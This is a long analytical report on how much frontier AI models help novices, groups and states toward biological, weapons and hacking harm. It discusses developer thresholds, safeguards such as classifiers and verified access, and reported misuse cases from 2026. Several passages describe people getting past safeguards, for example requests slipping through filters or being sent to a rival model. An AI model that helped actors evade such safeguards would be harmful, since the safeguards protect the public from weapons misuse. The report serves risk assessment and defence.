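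The policies do not explain this omission directly, but they suggest some reasons. Google says that low to medium resourced actors would probably get "the most CBRN uplift" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI tracks only "net new" risks, meaning harms that the actor could not have caused at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. The risk from a state that could already make a known weapon would probably not meet that test. CNAS (2024) gives another reason to focus on other actors, arguing that biological weapons are so unwieldy and imprecise that states are unlikely to use them on a large scale in the near term.

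These reasons are more convincing for known weapons than for novel ones. If a model helped a state finish the kind of engineered weapon that the Soviet Union apparently failed to develop, the danger would be new. Google's reason also depends on what "most" means, since a state could have the smaller risk ratio but the larger absolute gain.

Developers may also leave states out because they can do little to stop them. A government that cannot get an account with one company may be able to use another model, build its own or steal one. That is a good reason to choose different safeguards for states, but not to leave their uplift unmeasured.

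### The decision on Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, had reached either threshold. It treated the model as having reached CB-1, as it had with several earlier models. Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident about this, but it would have needed compelling evidence to decide otherwise.

The evidence for CB-1 came mainly from automated tests and expert reviewers. The system card describes no trial with people who match the CB-1 definition, such as science graduates working without a specialist. This matters less because Anthropic already had safeguards for CB-1 in place and says it may examine a threshold less closely in such cases. But it is hard to tell from the tests how much a beginner would gain.

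CB-2 was harder to judge. Generalist biologists using the model had outscored specialists in an exercise on crop disease, and some experts said it did work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do. In a test with unpublished genetic data, it matched the best of 57 people a biotechnology company had tested since 2018. But the model rarely produced original ideas, carried out plans after identifying flaws in them, and underestimated how errors add up over a long program.

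Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. The company gave less weight to the model's impressive test scores because models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. It also noted that getting the best results from a model still takes considerable expertise.

The conclusion depends heavily on how Anthropic words the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) described the danger from novel weapons in terms of moderately resourced actors, including teams with expert backing. It found that the best model of the time could not yet uplift well-resourced actors. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success.

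Helping a specialist is uplift by any ordinary definition, but the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons now depends on whether a model can replace one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the change among the policy revisions since February.

A good argument for the new wording is that it specifies what limits the team, a shortage of world-class experts. That limit fits a group such as al-Qaeda much better than a state program, which may already employ such experts. A model could greatly increase a state program's chance of success without reaching CB-2.

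Anthropic considered more than the threshold when it chose safeguards. It released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has the usual CB-1 protections and new filters that restrict advanced biological research. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic rated the remaining risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

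The card discusses states as actors that might steal the model. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model, but it did not believe that states were making this a priority. The actor best able to get around the safeguards may therefore be one whose uplift the threshold does not fully measure.

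### Mythos 5.1, its critics and Mythos 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic again decided that a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and the extra biology safeguards were again in place. The expert reviewers rated uplift on a scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert had yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

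The card lists two weaknesses beyond those Anthropic found in Mythos 5. The new model almost never invents citations, but it sometimes misstates what a real paper found. It also writes plans that ignore limits the user has given, such as a small staff. Both are evidence against the model reaching the CB-2 threshold, because a team without a specialist might not notice them. A team with specialists would catch more of these errors, so the weaknesses are less informative about how much the model could help a state program.

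Anthropic also acknowledges that the reviewers used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and it suspects that some weaknesses were worse in that version than in the one it released. The tests may therefore have understated the final model's capabilities, and Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

The outside review that accepted Anthropic's conclusion but objected to the small number of experts also argued that one automated test might have held the model back. In that test, people had two to three hours to analyse genetic data and design new sequences, while the model had two hours of computing and a limited amount of text to work with. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

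Anthropic's own results give this objection some support. In a second version of the test, the model had 24 hours, twice as much text and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and it did better on every measure. The earlier attempts may explain much of the improvement, so the results cannot show how much the extra resources helped.

The reviewers also pointed out that Anthropic had let outsiders test the model for risks from autonomous behaviour but had disclosed no similar check for chemical and biological risks. As far as they knew, it had added no automated test for CB-2 since May. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

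The criticism about outside checks seems the most important, because readers cannot examine what Anthropic's experts saw. The reviewers' agreement is only limited reassurance, because they relied on Anthropic's account of the evidence.

Anthropic kept the same two-part release for version 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This arrangement alone does not show how Anthropic rated 5.2 against the CB-2 threshold, since Mythos 5 and 5.1 were released the same way without reaching it.

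### Which safeguard is meant for whom

Most safeguards on public models are best suited to stopping novices. The main one is the classifier, an automatic filter that checks conversations and blocks dangerous content. A novice needs a lot of information from a model, and a filter can recognise this information because it has few innocent uses. An expert's questions overlap much more with ordinary research, so a filter narrow enough to leave working scientists alone will hinder an expert less.

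Anthropic's extra filters for Fable 5 cover more of this dual-use research, so they also affect more legitimate users. When a filter detects a restricted topic, an older and less capable model usually answers instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards for all topics combined were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Two months later, it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

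Verified-access programs are meant to give legitimate experts access to what filters block for the public. They check who the user is and what the work is for, so a vaccine researcher can ask questions that an unverified user cannot. Google similarly offers wider access to trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations, and treats this as a low-risk, restricted release.

Such checks work well against a trained individual with no institution, or a group with no convincing reason to do biology. They work less well against insiders, because they can confirm someone's job but not their intentions. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters had a professional reason to ask about anthrax, and the Soviet Union's Biopreparat passed for a civilian organisation.

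Both kinds of safeguard also have to cover everyone who can use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in coverage that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with this access, but Anthropic said that many of those vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors". These figures do not show that anyone misused the access.

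Governments need other measures for states and for the best-funded groups. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an August report by RAND that divides possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with science nearly as advanced as America's. The report covers only attacks at least ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic. RAND concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state by convincing its leaders that an attack would fail or do them more harm than good.

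Deterrence works badly on groups driven by ideology, which RAND considers easier to disrupt than to deter. Aum is a difficult case because it had the money to get around many shortages and was too committed to give up.

Treaties and intelligence are the other traditional ways of dealing with states, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, and American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq and al-Qaeda. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* adds that the convention predates today's AI and is poorly suited to the problems AI raises.

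AI companies may now be able to provide some of the missing intelligence, since they can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological cases the company found this way. RAND proposes combining such warnings with those from government agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA, because a pattern may be visible only when someone puts them together. Its nine proposals cover information, materials, detection and deterrence. Several would work less well if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

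### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Google warns in its framework that this may let people remove the safeguards and use any dangerous abilities the model has. Publishing the weights affects some safeguards more than others, so its effect also varies between the actors those safeguards are meant to stop.

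| Safeguard | Actors it mainly addresses | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Novices | The developer cannot make users run them |
| Verified access | Trained individuals and groups | There is no account to approve |
| Monitoring by the developer | Anyone who uses the developer's service | The developer cannot see private use |
| Protection against theft | States and other capable thieves | There is nothing left to steal |
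| Controls on materials | Novices and small groups | They still apply |
| Deterrence, treaties and intelligence | States | They still apply, but company warnings no longer help |

Publishing a model's weights probably makes the largest difference to people who could not otherwise have got unrestricted access. A novice or a small group gains a private copy without having to satisfy or deceive anyone who controls access. A state that could have stolen the model, or built something similar, gains less. After publication, the classes of actor differ much less in their access to AI, but still differ in skill, money, materials and organisation.

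A downloadable model also becomes part of the baseline for later models, so a new model with the same abilities adds little uplift. Google takes this into account and may accept weaker protection for its own model if a rival's public model is just as capable and has fewer safeguards. It may also publish a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

This is reasonable when Google is deciding about one model, because refusing to release it would prevent little harm. But if every developer reasons this way, a single poorly protected model could lead all of them to relax their safeguards. In its February report, Anthropic therefore set out to assess both the risk its models add beyond that of models already available and the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

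## What one developer saw different actors do in 2026

Developers base their thresholds mostly on tests with participants who mean no harm, but they can also observe how other people use their models. In September 2026, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people misused Claude for purposes including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons development and potentially dangerous biology. The actors ranged from a lone hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) to people working for states. They pursued their own aims on their own equipment, which no trial can reproduce. But they were not a random sample, and nobody had tested their abilities beforehand.

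The cases also understate what the best models could have contributed. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

### Speed, scale and depth

In its hacking cases, Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and looks for changes in speed, scale and depth. Speed is how fast the actor works, for example, how many hours pass between breaking into a company and taking its data. Scale is how many victims the actor can handle. Depth seems to mean how far AI lets the actor get into a target or a technical problem. An actor can gain in one without gaining in the others. For example, a thief who goes from robbing one company a month to robbing forty has gained scale, even if each robbery is as crude as before.

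Anthropic could observe only what actors did with AI, so it was estimating from experience when it wrote that a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The estimate may well be right, but there was no similar group working without AI to check it against. Comparing an established group's record before and after it adopted AI would come closer to a baseline, although the group's targets and their defences would also have changed.

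Anthropic used different measures for the other two groups of cases. For two of the weapons projects, it charted the work by engineering stage, from requirements to testing. For one of them, it also used technology readiness levels, a standard scale of how close a technology is to working in practice. These measures show how far a project got, and would be the same if the actor had written all the code by hand. For the biology cases, analysts read the conversations and judged how much Claude had contributed.

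For several actors, the best alternative to Claude was another AI model. A Chinese defence researcher ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude, and some hackers used models from several companies. Losing Claude would have reduced these people's capabilities less than losing all AI, so Claude's uplift would be smaller than the uplift from AI as a whole, even if both were measured perfectly.

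### Spies, students and a lone hacktivist

Anthropic's boldest claim is that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. It bases this claim mainly on comparing actors like these.

| Actor | Background | What Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operation | Methods and targets consistent with a known state-linked group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in government and defence |
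| Chinese-speaking group | Included two computing undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Suspected members of an established criminal network | Data on roughly 200 companies taken through one breached supplier |
| Hacktivist | One French-speaking person | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered |

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators used to treat sophisticated attacks as a sign of a government and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic says that this no longer works, and that the main difference between state and criminal hackers is now what they want. The attacks were mostly of familiar kinds, but they cost less because AI did work that used to require a staff.

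But the number of victims is a poor measure of whether the actors have become equally capable. The hacktivist targeted political parties, media outlets and think tanks, while the Russian operation targeted ministries, embassies and defence companies, which presumably defend themselves better. Spies also usually need to stay hidden for longer than someone who plans to publish what they steal. The hacktivist's fourteen break-ins are therefore weak evidence that the same person could have succeeded against the Russian operation's targets.

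There is also no clear novice among these actors. One of the Chinese undergraduates had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The ShinyHunters network was known for large data thefts and extortion. The hacktivist comes closest to being a novice, but had probably programmed before, given the ability to direct a set of AI agents and turn stolen records into a working search service. In the terms used for biology, most of these people look more like trained individuals or members of an organised group.

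That fits *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published some months before Anthropic's account. It cites the security company CrowdStrike's judgement that moderately resourced actors benefit most from AI. They know enough to check what a model produces, and they used to be short of staff. States have mostly refined what they could already do, while less skilled criminals often miss the errors in AI-written code. Some of this evidence comes from older and weaker models, but the September cases fit this account about as well as they fit Anthropic's. If moderately resourced actors have caught up with states, a sophisticated attack will no longer show that a state was behind it, even if less skilled criminals have not caught up.

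A larger set of cases gives the levelling claim some more support. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. They then removed technical skill from the score and checked how well it predicted the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

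But the score adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues say that it measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An unskilled attacker who relies on Claude for everything could score as highly as an expert who needs it for one difficult step. The weak correlation therefore shows that concerning users have all levels of skill, not that they are equally likely to succeed.

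People still chose the targets, reviewed what they had stolen and decided how to profit from it. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. When Anthropic described a largely automated espionage campaign in November 2025, it and outside specialists told CyberScoop that effective attacks of this kind still required skilled humans. Ten months later, in September 2026, Anthropic reported that the campaign's way of working had spread to every class of actor that had turned up in its investigations.

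### Weapons designers who already had the hardware

Anthropic describes six cases of conventional weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the cases, the actors were developing weapons or weapons software. Anthropic says these actors already had access to the hardware and expertise in it.

The Yemeni case went furthest towards a physical test. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two missile projects, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

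The failed test is weak evidence of how much Claude helped, since experienced rocket engineers have failed tests too. The cell's return to Claude within hours is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the cell had come to depend on Claude for diagnosis, the kind of help that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists badly needed and could not get. But Claude could only help explain the failure, and the cell still had to build and launch another rocket to test the explanation. Anthropic also acknowledges that it saw only part of the program, so it does not know what other engineers the cell had.

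Anthropic did not name the group behind the cell. The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control northern Yemen. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Hazam al-Assad of the Houthi political bureau, who called the idea that the movement relied on help from AI "unreasonable and illogical" and said it had its own production capabilities. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the Houthis do have an arsenal of drones and missiles, and Anthropic also found that the weapons designers already had expertise. If the cell belonged to the Houthis, it is hard to place in a table of actor classes, because they are a non-state group that governs territory and has a foreign state's support.

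The other weapons designers started with even greater advantages. A small team of Russian freelancers, with ties to a university that houses a federal research centre, worked on software for attack drones and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. In China, someone Anthropic associates with a defence manufacturer used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval weapon, and had Claude critique each draft as a hostile reviewer. Another Chinese user, whom Anthropic believes to be a defence researcher, developed 12 versions of a suite of military planning software. Claude mainly saved these people time, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them would have been unable to do the work without it.

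Two further cases involved no weapons design. In one, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for foreign goods that suppliers could not sell directly to Russia. Claude and other automated tools took over much of a clerk's job, but the bureau still needed the goods. Parts are scarce in Yemen too, and a model that can write a drone's software cannot replace them. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Yemeni Authorities Seize Drone Components Destined for Houthi-Controlled Areas* (2025), customs and security forces stopped more than 3,000 electronic components at a border crossing.

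### Scientists with state links

All five biology cases involved working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

Several of the projects had links to a state. In one grant application, civilian researchers planned to study a mosquito-borne virus at a military research institute. Another came from a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. Two projects on venoms and toxins belonged to state-supported research programs and had largely medical aims. In the remaining case, a scientist with credible institutional backing used thousands of messages over several weeks to plan research on bird flu.

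Claude's contribution varied between projects. Anthropic judged that some of its weakest models had given the bird flu researcher "primarily clerical assistance" with data analysis and study design. Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, drafted the high-containment laboratory's entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Even if this saved a scientist weeks of planning, the laboratory would still have had to do the experiments.

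Those two cases differ more because of the models than because of the scientists. Anthropic's classifiers had kept the bird flu researcher away from its stronger models, so that case shows how much help a trained person got from a weak model but not how much they could have used. By design, the classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through because it concerned novel compounds rather than known weapons.

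A more basic difficulty in calling any of this uplift is that the research was dual use. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes him and two people who had reviewed the findings before publication. Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said they were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking help from AI.

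Both reviewers went further than Anthropic did. Their suspicion is reasonable, since some of the work was for a military institute and the users had concealed who they were. Anthropic also points out that people who work for a weapons program may not know it, and gives the Soviet Union's Biopreparat as an example. But scientists barred from a useful tool because of where they live also have an innocent reason to hide who they are, and the published evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

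Some news coverage blurred the cases further. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, quotes Anthropic's line that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" without saying that it comes from the section on hacking. In a story about biological weapons, a reader would take the line to mean that amateurs can now make them, but none of the five cases involved amateurs. The article also says that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity" in a 30-day search. Anthropic describes most of them as ordinary civilian science.

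### Whom a developer can see

Anthropic publishes a case only if the actor used Claude and Anthropic noticed the activity, learned enough to understand what the actor was doing, and judged the case worth publishing. It says the cases it chose "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Guru and colleagues similarly selected the 832 accounts in the earlier study for having enough detail to analyse.

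This matters a lot to the levelling claim. Suppose unskilled and skilled hackers both use a model, and the developer publishes only the serious attacks.

| Hypothetical example | Unskilled hackers | Skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who try | 1,000 | 50 |
| Serious attacks, all published | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate | 2% | 40% |

A skilled hacker would be 20 times as likely to succeed, but a reader of the published cases would see 20 attacks by each class and might conclude that skill no longer matters. To tell whether it does, we would need to know how many people in each class tried and failed. A developer may have some of this data, since failed attempts also leave records, but published case studies leave it out.

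In biology, the filters make trained people more likely than novices to appear in the reported cases. The search that turned up 35 research efforts covered activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", so it was unlikely to find a novice working at home. A novice who asks openly for help with a weapon will probably be refused, and the case may not seem novel enough to write about. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 100 national security experts saw AI's main threat as lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states, and five cases involving scientists are not enough to refute that view.

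Detection also misses some highly capable actors. Anthropic remarks that openly stating a malicious aim is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, and that more capable ones hide behind plausible research. The most careful state programs may therefore be missing from its records, along with anyone who uses a downloaded model. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that when Claude refused the most sensitive requests from the researchers planning work at the military institute, their platform sent those requests to a rival's model. Basu aptly compares AI companies to intelligence agencies, but a company that can watch only its own customers has a large blind spot.

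Outsiders can check little of what Anthropic says it saw. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the media repeat the company's unverifiable claims without questioning them. After the espionage disclosure of November 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get freely available models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the conclusion that powerful models need controlled access, which is a reason to want independent checks. Some cases have been partly confirmed. Two months earlier, Microsoft had published an account of methods used in the Russian espionage operation, and outside investigators gave Anthropic the tip that led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The biology cases are much harder to check because the names and places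 have been removed.

### Where labour was the shortage

If the pattern is real and not just a product of these filters, the explanation is fairly simple. Hacking is largely skilled computer work, and a model can now do much of it. It can write a program, run it, detect the error and try again within minutes, at little cost. Lone hackers were usually limited most by the amount of labour they could put in, and AI now supplies that labour.

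In weapons development and biology, only part of the work takes place on a computer. A model can finish that part quickly, but the next step depends on the result of a launch or a laboratory experiment. People without a rocket or a laboratory can't get that result, so they have a plan but can't use the model's next piece of advice. Claude replaced software engineers whom the Yemeni cell would otherwise have had to find, but it was useful only because the cell already had rockets.

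AI does not automatically narrow the gap between a lone hacker and a state unit, even when the work is all software. Suppose the hacker can do one person's work and the unit can do the work of 50. Whether the gap narrows depends on whether AI adds a fixed amount of labour to each organisation or to each person in it.

| Hypothetical example | Lone hacker | State unit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 50 | 50 to 1 |
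| AI adds ten workers to each organisation | 11 | 60 | About 5 to 1 |
| AI adds ten workers to each person | 11 | 550 | 50 to 1 |

The lone hacker's capacity rises elevenfold whether the same help goes to each organisation or to each person. The field becomes much more level if each organisation gets the same help, but if each person does, the state keeps its lead and gains 500 workers while the hacker gains ten. The claim that AI levels the field therefore depends on something limiting the state's gains, such as a shortage of worthwhile targets or of staff who can supervise so many agents.

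Government surveillance looks more like the bottom row. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Klein says that AI makes state-backed surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. Individual officials and contractors can automate work that once took teams, and a security service has many officials. According to Basu, a single consultant in Mali relied mainly on Claude to engineer a system to monitor 25 million phones. Claude let one person do the work of a team of engineers, but a private citizen with the same software would have had no access to a national phone network.

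Even when the work is entirely digital, AI does not always put different actors on an equal footing. Propaganda is one example, though AI has made it very cheap to produce. Anthropic found a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 fake news sites. Most of the articles drew little visible response. The propaganda that reached the most real people went out through state media, including radio and global television. Claude could write for both kinds of operation, but only the state media outlets already had an audience.

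## What the cases share, where they differ and whether pooling misleads

The table below compares the historical programs, the experiments and the 2026 misuse cases. Its entries are judgements, and some depend on open disputes, such as whether al-Qaeda ever had a lethal strain of anthrax.

| Case | Actor class | Binding constraint | What was missing | What AI could plausibly supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
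| Soviet Union | State | Institutes could not learn from one another | Management, some information | Teaching in genetics, and links between teams if leaders allowed them |
| Iraq | State | Few experienced specialists, and staff afraid to report failure | People, management | Some specialist advice |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biology | Organised group | The wrong expertise, and no way to tell why the work failed | People, management | A second opinion |
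| Aum Shinrikyo, chemistry | Organised group | Haste, fear and bad decisions | Management | Some missing expertise, if leaders listened |
| Anthrax letters, if the FBI is right | Trained individual with inside access | Almost nothing, once he was willing | Very little | Very little |
| Al-Qaeda's anthrax program | Organised group | A specialist, and perhaps the strain | People, perhaps materials | Part of a specialist's advice |
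| Nth Country Experiment | Design team of a small state | Nuclear material, which the experiment left out | Materials | A faster design |
| Active Site's trial | Lone novices in a supplied laboratory | Right choices and practical skill | Information, practice | Better choices |
| Zhang and colleagues' computer study | Lone novices | Specialist knowledge | Information | Much of it |
| Anthropic's trial of April 2026 | Trained individuals | Knowledge outside their own specialties | Information, judgement | Better plans, though none that would work |
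| Hackers disrupted in 2026 | Trained individuals and groups | Hours of skilled work | People | Most of the work |
| Yemeni weapons cell | Armed group, perhaps with a state's support | Software engineers, and probably parts | People, materials | Programming and diagnosis |
| State-linked scientists, 2026 | State or close to one | Unclear, perhaps time | Unclear | Analysis and drafting |

### What was missing

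A lack of published information alone did not stop any of the historical actors. In five of the seven historical rows, the main shortage was of people or management. In the experiments with novices and trained biologists, information was always part of what the participants lacked.

Experimental design explains some of this contrast. Active Site gave its novices a laboratory, materials, a clear goal and a wage, and the computer-based studies needed no laboratory. Participants therefore lacked little except knowledge and skill. The uplift measured in such a study may be much larger than the uplift for a real actor who has other shortages too.

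The historical record has the opposite bias. The table includes only actors who got far enough for somebody to write about them. Someone who reads about a weapon for a week, finds it too difficult and gives up leaves no record. Lack of information may have stopped many such people, most of whom would have been novices. Much of the evidence on the Soviet Union and Iraq also comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who was studying how organisations use expertise and so was likely to notice when they used it badly.

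A shortage of people can mean a shortage of labour, expertise, professional standing or management, and AI can relieve some of these much better than others. It can replace a good deal of labour, as it did for the hackers, and some expertise, as it did for the Yemeni cell. It cannot replace the professional standing that al-Qaeda wanted from a scientist. AI looks least useful where management was lacking, as under Saddam Hussein and Shoko Asahara.

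A lack of technique did not stop one well-known attacker. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay on Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper, describes how the Norwegian ultranationalist in their case study worked without formal scientific training. He learned from online sources, chose between alternatives when instructions did not fit his situation, and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. He did this years before chatbots could help, so a model could at most have saved him time. A less persistent person with the same education might have gained much more from a model, because the attacker had used persistence in place of an adviser.

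### Differences within a class

The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on its program, more than 400 times Iraq's $80 million, although the Iraqi figure covers only the program's last five years. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) cites an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million on weapons, adjusted for inflation. That figure covers chemical as well as biological weapons, and Bleek's is lower. If the $60 million estimate is roughly right, Iraq's budget was much closer to that of Aum, a religious group, than to the Soviet Union's.

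Righetti classifies actors by team size, training and budget, and mentions states only as likely sponsors of the larger groups. A "somewhat capable group" has up to tens of people with relevant doctorates, a moderately sophisticated facility and a budget of $1 million to $100 million. Iraq's and Aum's budgets would both fit that range. Two more of the five classes consist of one to five people with $10,000 to $1 million, and differ only in education and possible access to a university laboratory.

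Trained individuals differ just as much, because only some have an insider's access. Even a single organisation can have a different baseline in each field, as Aum did in biology and chemistry.

Actors vary somewhat within each of the four classes, so a figure for "states" based on the Soviet Union would have been a poor guide to Iraq. Dividing actors by class is still useful if members of a class resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders in whatever respect a study measures. Grouping people by training probably meets that condition when the study uses written questions about biology. For a complete weapons program, which also depends on money and management, "state" and "group" may be too broad to meet it.

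Which class gains most may also depend on the AI capability. The experts cited in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* expected one capability to considerably help moderately capable groups, smaller groups and highly skilled individuals. They expected another to help smaller groups, highly skilled individuals and novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. The same paper suggests that specialists would gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If so, a study that scores only whether people finish a task would miss much of what specialists gain.

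### The arithmetic of pooling

Pooling means reporting one uplift figure for actors of different classes, or applying one class's figure to another. To see how this affects the figures, suppose 1,000 novices and 10 expert teams attempt the same harmful project, first without AI and then with it.

| Invented example | 1,000 novices | 10 expert teams | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes without AI | 1 | 2 | 3 |
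| Expected successes with AI | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Risk ratio | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Absolute gain for each actor | 0.2 percentage points | 10 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |
| Added successes | 2 | 1 | 3 |

AI triples the novices' chance of success and raises the expert teams' by half. Pooling the two groups makes it look as if AI doubles the chance of success, which is wrong for both. The pooled absolute gain is close to the novices' gain but less than a thirtieth of the expert teams'.

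The pooled ratio is an average of the two classes' ratios, weighted by each class's share of the successes that would have happened without AI. Novices account for one of those three successes and expert teams for two, so the pooled ratio is (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 1.5) = 2. If there were 4,000 novices instead of 1,000, AI would raise the number of successes from 6 to 15, and the pooled ratio would be 2.5, even though the model and its effect on each person would be the same. Two laboratories that tested the same model on different mixes of people could therefore report different uplift without either making a mistake.

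Novices account for two of the three added successes, but they add more harm than expert teams only if an expert team's success does less than twice as much harm as a novice's. If it does five times as much, the expert teams add 5 units of harm and the novices add 2. The pooled ratio is 2 however much the harms differ. Experts may be able to attempt weapons that novices cannot, so the difference could plausibly be much more than a factor of two, but uplift studies do not usually estimate it.

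Pooling also hides which class a new model has helped. Suppose the next model adds two more successes.

| Invented example | Novices | Expert teams | Pooled risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 2 | |
| Current model | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Next model, if it helps novices more | 5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Next model, if it helps expert teams more | 3 | 5 | 2.7 |

A developer who saw only the rise from 2.0 to 2.7 would know that the danger had grown but not what to do about it. Better filters would make sense for the first change, while the second would need more emphasis on identity checks, monitoring and controls on materials.

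Outside trials, AI can also change how many people try. Suppose the current model also leads 10,000 novices to make an attempt instead of 1,000. At the same success rates, novices would succeed 30 times and expert teams 3 times, for a total eleven times the original. But the success rate over all attempts would rise only from 0.30% to 0.33%, because most of the new attempts would come from the people least likely to succeed. The ratio of those two rates is 1.1, lower than the ratio for either class. A randomised trial avoids this problem because the researchers decide how many people of each kind take part, but a comparison of real attempts before and after a model's release would not.

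Pooling would mislead less if AI multiplied every class's chance of success by the same factor. The pooled ratio would then be right for every class, although the absolute gains would still differ. There is little evidence on how similar the ratios are, because OpenAI's 2024 test of experts and students was inconclusive.

Adding the classes together is reasonable when the aim is to estimate total harm. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines may want that total. But calculating it first requires knowing how many actors each class contains, how much AI helps each of them, and how much harm each would do.

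### Do the numbers make novices the only class that matters?

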